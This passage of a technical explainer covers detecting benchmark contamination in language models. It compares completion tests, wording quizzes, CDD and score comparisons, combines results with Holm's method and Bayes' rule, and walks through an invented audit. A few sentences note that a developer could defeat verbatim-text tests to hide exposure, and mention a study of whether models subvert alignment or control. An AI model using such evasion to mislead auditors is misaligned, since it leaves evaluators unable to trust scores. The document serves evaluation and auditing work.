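| CDD | Text | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Max-K% | Probabilities | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| LiRA | Probabilities and a second model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the fall in the last three rows. They found that reinforcement learning made the models more confident about questions they hadn't seen, which narrowed the gap between the two halves of each benchmark. For a text-only auditor, the first two rows matter more, because those tests were already close to chance before reinforcement learning.

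The completion test probably gave this result because fine-tuning taught the models to write a solution when given a question, while the test asked them to write the end of the question itself. This fits what Yax and colleagues found with answer-only training. CDD may fail because a model can reason its way to the same result in many different words. Even when Wang and colleagues raised the limit for near-identical answers tenfold, to a difference of half their length, CDD did little better than chance.

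The scores remained inflated after reinforcement learning. The contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6%, about 5 points more than the 40.5% scored by a model that had the same two stages of training without the test questions. Before reinforcement learning, the gap was 8.8 points. Wang and colleagues give the remaining inflation as 7.14 points because they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning.

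In the second experiment, four models that could already reason well received their final training on the test questions. Their average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The AUC was 0.50 to 0.57 for completion and 0.50 to 0.56 for CDD. Even LiRA, the best of the ten methods tested, reached only 0.52 to 0.66.

The models had become about equally confident on the questions they had seen and those they had not. Some of the rise in scores may therefore be a real improvement on questions of this kind. The main results give a single score for each benchmark, so they don't show how much of the gain was limited to the half the models had seen. An auditor who compares scores on old and new items would detect only the gain limited to that half.

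All of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger one might memorize more of the text. But the results are a good reason not to conclude that a reasoning model is uncontaminated just because it failed to complete a benchmark's questions. A provider that wanted to hide exposure could also defeat tests that look for verbatim text.

### Items met during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to test items. The model writes attempts at each question, and the training rewards those that reach the official answer. The model never has to reproduce the benchmark's text, so a completion test is unlikely to detect this contamination.

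It is unclear how much this kind of exposure raises scores. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference when they included test questions only at this stage. Qwen scored 39.7% with the questions and 40.5% without them, while Llama scored 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. However, their training runs were much shorter than those behind many published reasoning models.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a detector for such items, called Self-Critique:

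1. Ask the question and keep the model's greedy answer.
2. Show the model that answer and ask it for a different solution.
3. Calculate the entropy at each token of both answers.
4. Compare the two series of entropies. A close match suggests that the model met the question in reinforcement learning.

The idea is that a model rewarded for one route to an answer will have trouble leaving it. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

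H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Because the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, Self-Critique needs token probabilities and can't run on text alone. An auditor could make the same two requests and compare the wording or method of the solutions instead, but that would be a new test, and its error rate would have to be measured separately. It would also share CDD's weakness on easy problems that have only one natural solution.

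Details of how a benchmark grades answers may be more revealing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks with hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 63. When the researchers prefilled the start of each model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 and 6 of 66, respectively.

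An automatic judge identified these cases, and some requirements may be guessable. For example, one task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, but music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. An earlier audit that the paper cites has better evidence. After its researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept applying the old rule. This suggests exposure after pretraining but does not show whether it came from reinforcement learning or another stage.

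Errors in a benchmark's answer key may help detect contamination for the same reason. Rewarding a model for matching a wrong official answer directly pushes the model toward learning that answer, even though it never sees the benchmark's wording in a worked solution.

### A single copy in a very large corpus

A benchmark of 1,000 items with 200 tokens each contains 200,000 tokens. Soofi S's corpus has 27 trillion tokens, so a single copy of the benchmark would make up about one token in 135 million. The model may memorize almost none of the benchmark. In earlier trials, neither CDD nor the ordering test could reliably detect a single copy.

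Scores can be more sensitive to contamination than completions are, because a multiple-choice answer depends on how the options' probabilities compare. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. If the right option has a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one has 0.25, even a small increase from contamination can change the answer.

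A completion test needs a much bigger change. Suppose exposure raises the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from 50% to 60%. If the predictions are independent, the chance of completing 25 tokens in a row rises from about 3 in 100 million to

0.6^25 ≈ 3 in a million

The model has become almost 100 times as likely to complete the passage, but an auditor with a few hundred items would probably still find no matches.

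In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text that contained different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Performance improved with contamination, and even one copy had a measurable effect. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is hard to predict. A larger model may learn more from one copy, but it usually also trains on more text afterward, which can weaken what it learned.

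A score comparison can also miss a small effect. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing sets of that size would usually miss 2 points of inflation, even if the sets were equally hard. The context test by Lau and colleagues is better suited to detecting contamination with such a small effect because it combines weak signals from many items, but it gave unclear results on strong commercial models.

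### Which tests miss which exposure

The table combines the results of trials with inferences from how each test works. "No data" marks combinations that none of these studies tested.

| Exposure | Completion | Wording quizzes | Sampling for memorization | Score comparison | Wrong keys and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many exact copies | Often detects it | Often detect it | Often detects it | Detects it if the score is inflated | Detect it if the benchmark contains them |
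| One exact copy in a very large corpus | Usually misses it | Probably miss it | CDD misses it; the context test may detect it across a dataset | Misses small effects | Probably miss it |
| Reworded items | Misses it unless numbers or names survive | Probably miss it | CDD sometimes detects it | New items may reveal it; paraphrases often miss it | Wrong answers may survive; marker phrases may not |
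| Translated items | Probably misses it in the original language | Weak and inconsistent | No data | New items may reveal it | Wrong answers may survive; marker phrases may not |
| Questions with new worked solutions, in a reasoning model | Close to chance (AUC 0.50–0.57) | No data | CDD close to chance (AUC 0.50–0.58) | Detects only gains that don't carry over to new items | New solutions may correct the wrong keys |
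| Items met only in reinforcement learning | Probably misses it | Probably miss it | No data | Detects it if the score is inflated | May detect it, since training rewards the official answer |

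## Combining the results into a verdict

When an audit includes several tests, their results often conflict. A model may pick out a benchmark's original wording nine times in ten and still fail to complete a single item. The auditor has to decide what such results mean together, preferably using rules chosen before the results are in.

### How much the tests disagree

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) applies five tests to eight benchmarks. Three of the tests need only text: completion with guided instruction, a version of the Data Contamination Quiz, and a new quiz in which the model picks which of four items comes next in the benchmark's file. The other two, Min-K% and the ordering test, need token probabilities, so the researchers could run them on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but not on GPT-4 or Claude 3.

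Claude 3 picked out the original wording of GSM8K's test questions 91% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It identified the next question only 16% of the time and completed none of the ten questions it was given. Llama 3 showed the reverse pattern on IMDB's test reviews, identifying the next review 86% of the time and the original wording 41% of the time. But if neighbouring reviews in the file often discuss the same film, a model could identify the next one without having been trained on the file.

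Samuel and colleagues also ranked all their results by each test and compared the rankings. They scored completion by its p-value, and a low p-value suggests exposure, so perfect agreement between completion and the wording quiz would give a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.07. No pair of tests had a correlation stronger than 0.32 in either direction.

Researchers can also interpret the same kind of result differently. OpenAI had reported that about a fifth of DROP overlapped with GPT-4's training data, and Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz also pointed to exposure. Samuel and colleagues concluded that none of their tests detected contamination, although GPT-4 chose the original wording of DROP's test items 57% of the time. They discounted that result because GPT-4 scored well above chance on every benchmark, which suggested that it was spotting the substituted synonyms. They didn't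 test the model on unseen items, so their data can't show which interpretation is right.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on predetermined fractions of six benchmarks so that its exposure in the trial was known. They kept the questions but replaced the official answers with worked solutions the model had written. The table shows some results for the two commonly used text-only tests.

| Benchmark | Share in training | Quiz before | Quiz after | Completion before | Completion after |
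|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100% | 29% | 33% | No matches | No matches |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33% | 38% | No matches | No matches |
| HumanEval | 25% | 75% | 76% | 4 near matches | No matches |
| GSM8K, training split | 25% | 60% | 37% | 1 near match | No matches |

With 100 quiz items per benchmark, a rise of four or five points could easily be due to chance. The completion test's match rule would have flagged HumanEval before the fine-tuning but not after.

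Min-K% did no better, though for a different reason than the paper gives. After training, its values fell by 1.73 on the test split of the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, which the model had not seen, and by only slightly more, 1.78, on the half-exposed training split. Samuel and colleagues call the fall itself surprising, but they have presumably dropped the minus sign, since all their values are positive and an average log probability can't be above zero. In that case, a fall means that the text became more likely, as expected.

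### The assumptions behind the tests

In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions that detection methods rely on. Their experiments and earlier work show that six can fail. The other two are that a model exposed to an item can supply its hidden details, as TS-Guessing assumes, and that the model will score worse on altered items. Fu and colleagues didn't test these two because they depend on very specific conditions, so neither has passed a general test.

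Their experiments tested three assumptions about how a model treats text it has seen: that it gives the text a higher probability, ranks more of the text's tokens among its top guesses, and is more certain about what comes next. They compared single items from the training and test splits of the same datasets. On pretraining data, all three kinds of measure performed close to chance, with average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on the datasets they highlight.

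On one medical dataset used for fine-tuning, perplexity reached an AUC of 0.994 and the certainty measures about 0.93. On the same model and items, the measures of top guesses scored between 0.41 and 0.49, no better than chance. Whether an auditor detected the exposure would therefore have depended on which measure they used. All these measures used token probabilities, but completion tests and CDD rely on similar assumptions.

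A model may recognize text in a quiz that it can't reproduce in a completion test, so the two tests can give different results without either being wrong. Samuel and colleagues argue that the tests cannot all be correct, which is true if each result is treated as a verdict on whether the model was trained on the benchmark.

### What still holds for the models of 2026

Findings about contamination in GPT-4 or Claude 3 do not describe current models, but the tests still give conflicting results. In trials Lau and colleagues published in November 2026, the context test separated exposed from unexposed datasets on the open model OLMo 7B with an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.542 for completion, 0.472 for SaMIA and 0.346 for SimMIA.

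The finding that detection fails when models are trained on benchmark questions with new worked solutions also holds up. Wang and colleagues later found that completion tests and CDD performed close to chance on reasoning models trained that way. Claims about single items remain much weaker than claims about datasets.

The context test works well on whole datasets in open models, which contradicts the most pessimistic reading of the 2024 papers, that text-only tests don't work at all. Samuel and colleagues tried five methods, none of them similar to the context test. The test's results on commercial models are unclear, so an auditor can't assume it is as accurate there.

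### Rules to set before the first query

Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of 373 studies offers a useful model for handling conflicting evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban compared studies claim by claim instead of counting how many were on each side, and separated what a study measured from what its authors inferred. An auditor can treat tests the same way:

1. Write down the claim about exposure and the claim about score inflation separately, and list the tests that bear on each.
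2. For every test, fix the items, controls, settings and threshold, and decide what would make the run invalid.
3. Group the tests that read the same signal. Choose one from each group as the main test and use the others only as checks on it.
4. Correct the thresholds for the number of main tests.
5. Report every test, including the ones that found nothing or failed to run.

Keeping the claims separate prevents a false conflict, because exposure and inflation can each occur without the other.

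The third step matters because tests can share a weakness. Asking the model to complete items from 40%, 60% and 80% of their text is one test at three settings. The Data Contamination Quiz and DE-COP can both flag a clean model if the originals sound more natural than the paraphrases.

For the fourth step, the auditor can divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses less contamination. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, stopping at the first failure. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, the next below 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the last below 0.05. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the first two pass, whereas simple division would accept only the first. Both methods remain valid when the tests are not independent.

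### How much a flag should change the auditor's mind

Even a flag that survives this correction has to be weighed against how likely exposure was to begin with. Bayes' rule does this. Suppose the auditor starts with a 30% probability that the model was exposed to a benchmark, called the prior. The test flags 60% of exposed benchmarks, its sensitivity, and 5% of unexposed ones. After a flag,

P(exposed | flag) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 84%

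After a clean result,

P(exposed | clean) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%

In 1,000 such audits, 300 models would have been exposed. The test would flag 180 of those and 35 of the other 700, so 35 of the 215 flags would be false alarms. It would also pass 120 exposed models as clean.

The same test means different things for a little-known benchmark and a famous one:

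| Prior | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 2% |
| 30% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 98% | 63% |

For an old public benchmark, a prior of 30% is probably too low. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most, if not all, public test sets with published answers eventually end up in commonly used pretraining data. If the prior is 80%, a clean result from a test that misses 40% of cases doesn't lower the probability of contamination much.

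These figures also depend on knowing the false positive rate. If the auditor ran the test on 20 unexposed datasets and got no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a flag would raise a 30% prior to only about 65%.

Odds make it easier to combine several tests. A prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.05 = 12, which gives 36 to 7, or 84% again. A flag from a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the odds to 432 to 7, or 98%. But if the second test shares the first one's weakness, it might flag 80% of the exposed models that the first test flagged and 50% of the unexposed ones. Its flag would then multiply the odds by only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, raising the probability from 84% to 89%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 84%.

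### An invented audit from start to finish

This example is invented. Harbor is a benchmark of 1,200 short-answer science questions, published with its answers in January 2025. Model M has a training cut-off of January 2026. After that date, Harbor's writers produced 400 new questions using the original procedure, and a word-count classifier could barely distinguish them from the originals.

The auditor planned three tests. In the completion test, Model M is given the first 60% of a question and has to supply the rest exactly. In the wording quiz, it has to pick out the original question from among three paraphrases. A model released before Harbor was written takes the same quiz, to show how often the original can be identified from its wording alone. The third test compares the drop in Model M's accuracy on reworded Harbor questions with the drop on reworded new questions. The auditor chose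 Holm's method and one-sided tests in advance.

| Test | Harbor questions | New questions | Planned comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 3 of 200 exact | 1 of 200 exact | 1 point more matches | 0.31 |
| Wording quiz | 96 of 200 correct (48%) | 58 of 200 correct (29%) | 15 points, after subtracting the older model's gap | 0.011 |
| Rewording | 4-point drop on 400 | 2-point drop on 400 | 2 points of excess drop | 0.21 |

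The older model found 31% of the Harbor originals and 27% of the new ones. Subtracting its 4-point gap from Model M's 19-point gap leaves 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. The quiz's p-value is below Holm's first threshold of 0.017. The next smallest p-value, 0.21, is above the second threshold of 0.025, so the auditor stops there.

The negative completion result only slightly weakens the evidence from the positive quiz result. In trials on open models, the quiz flagged 60% of exposed datasets and 5% of unexposed ones. The completion test flagged only 20% and 2%, so a negative result is nearly as likely with exposure as without it and multiplies the odds of exposure by 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82. From a prior of 30%, the quiz result raises the probability of exposure to 84%, and the completion result then lowers it to 81%.

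That calculation treats the two tests as independent, but a model that memorized enough to pass the quiz may also be more likely to complete items. If the completion test would flag 40% of exposed models that the quiz had flagged, a clean completion result is stronger evidence against exposure, and the probability falls to 76%. The choice of prior matters more than this correction. Assuming independence, a prior of 10% gives a probability of 52%, and a prior of 60% gives 94%. The error rates also may not carry over to Model M. The auditor should therefore publish the test results themselves so that readers can apply their own priors.

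The rewording test does not establish inflation, because the excess drop, measured against the new questions, has a 95% interval from about −3 to 7 points. An auditor who used only the Harbor questions could easily have overstated the case, because Model M got 34 of them right only in the original wording and 18 right only in the paraphrase, which gives a p-value of about 0.027 on McNemar's test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 2 points, the auditor would need about 3,800 questions in each group, more than three times as many as Harbor contains.

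The auditor may publish this sentence:

> Model M recognized the original wording of Harbor questions more often than that of matched new questions. This suggests that its training data included some Harbor questions or close copies, but a completion test did not confirm this. We could not tell from our score comparison whether its Harbor score is inflated.

The data do not support this one:

> The developer trained Model M on the Harbor test set, which inflated its score.

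Model M may have learned some of the questions from a forum or a derived dataset. The audit found no evidence that it learned them from Harbor's own file, that it learned the whole test set, or that its score is inflated. But the audit doesn't show that the score is sound either, because the interval allows several points of inflation, and rewording the questions can't detect inflation that carries over to the new wording.

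### Matching the wording to the evidence

The same approach works for other outcomes. An auditor can settle the wording in advance along with the thresholds:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The test failed a basic check, for example because the model did not continue the text | "The test was inconclusive." |
| The tests worked on text the model had almost certainly seen, and none flagged the benchmark | "These tests detected no exposure." |
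| One main test flags the benchmark after correction | "The results suggest exposure to some items or close copies." |
| Two tests with different weaknesses flag it, or the model reproduces long, unpredictable passages from several items | "There is strong evidence of exposure." |
| The model scores lower on matched new items, and the interval for the gap excludes zero | "The score appears to be inflated by about this many points," with the interval |

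Only the last row concerns the score. Accusing a company of training on a particular file requires stronger evidence than behaviour that exposure would explain. The model might reproduce a planted marker that appears only in that file, or someone might inspect the training data.

### What further access would settle

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. Two of their points apply to contamination. These auditors can't study a system's output filters separately from the model, so they may not know why a completion failed. And a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem.

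"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" treats access to training data and documentation as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. Even an auditor with a full copy of a model's weights can't look up what the model was trained on.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because querying shows how it behaves in practice. For contamination, the two positions are compatible. Inspecting the training data can settle whether a model was exposed to a question, but measuring how well it answers new questions still requires querying it.

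**Token probabilities** would not necessarily improve detection. In Lau and colleagues' trials, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unexposed datasets, Min-K% and CoDeC, which use token probabilities, detected 13% and 70% of the exposed ones, while the text-only context test detected 89%. For Harbor, probabilities would be most useful for the ordering test, if the questions are in arbitrary order. A flag from that test would suggest that the model had trained on a copy of the file, which the quiz cannot show.

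A search of the training data would show much more directly whether the model was exposed to the benchmark. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that can count a string's occurrences in 46 terabytes of text, mostly web pages, within seconds. They cut each benchmark question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated the share that appeared anywhere in the text. They labelled a question "clean" if the share was below 20%, "suspicious" if it was at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it was 80% or more.

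Twelve of 24 benchmarks had more than trivial overlap. The highest rate was about 40%, for the reading comprehension benchmark SQuAD. Overlap for such benchmarks was measured by searching for the passages rather than the questions. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match doesn't show that the question or answer was there too.

An outsider can run this search only on public text. The results show what a developer could have collected, which is a good basis for a prior, but they don't show what a particular model was trained on. When Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024, no developer had disclosed the full training data for any of them.

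**A provider's own overlap report** could fill that gap if it gave the matching rule, the number of matching items and the model's score with and without them. The matching rule matters most, because an exact search misses reworded and translated items. The difference between the two scores would be only a rough estimate of how much contamination raised the result, since items that appear online may be easier than the rest.

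Outside evaluators began to get deeper access in late 2026, but so far for purposes other than detecting contamination. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the work as risk assessment. It says that the company can't publish some information, including training information, and gives evaluators deep access instead. That access may include details of the training data, but Anthropic doesn't promise that evaluators can search the data for benchmark items. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should be able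 to see.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organizations will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. None of the stated aims includes searching for benchmark items. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant.

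Deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, and a developer would have less to hide in a contamination search. An evaluator inside Model M's developer could publish the number of Harbor's 1,200 questions that appear in the training data, the matching rule, and the model's score on the remaining questions, without quoting the data.
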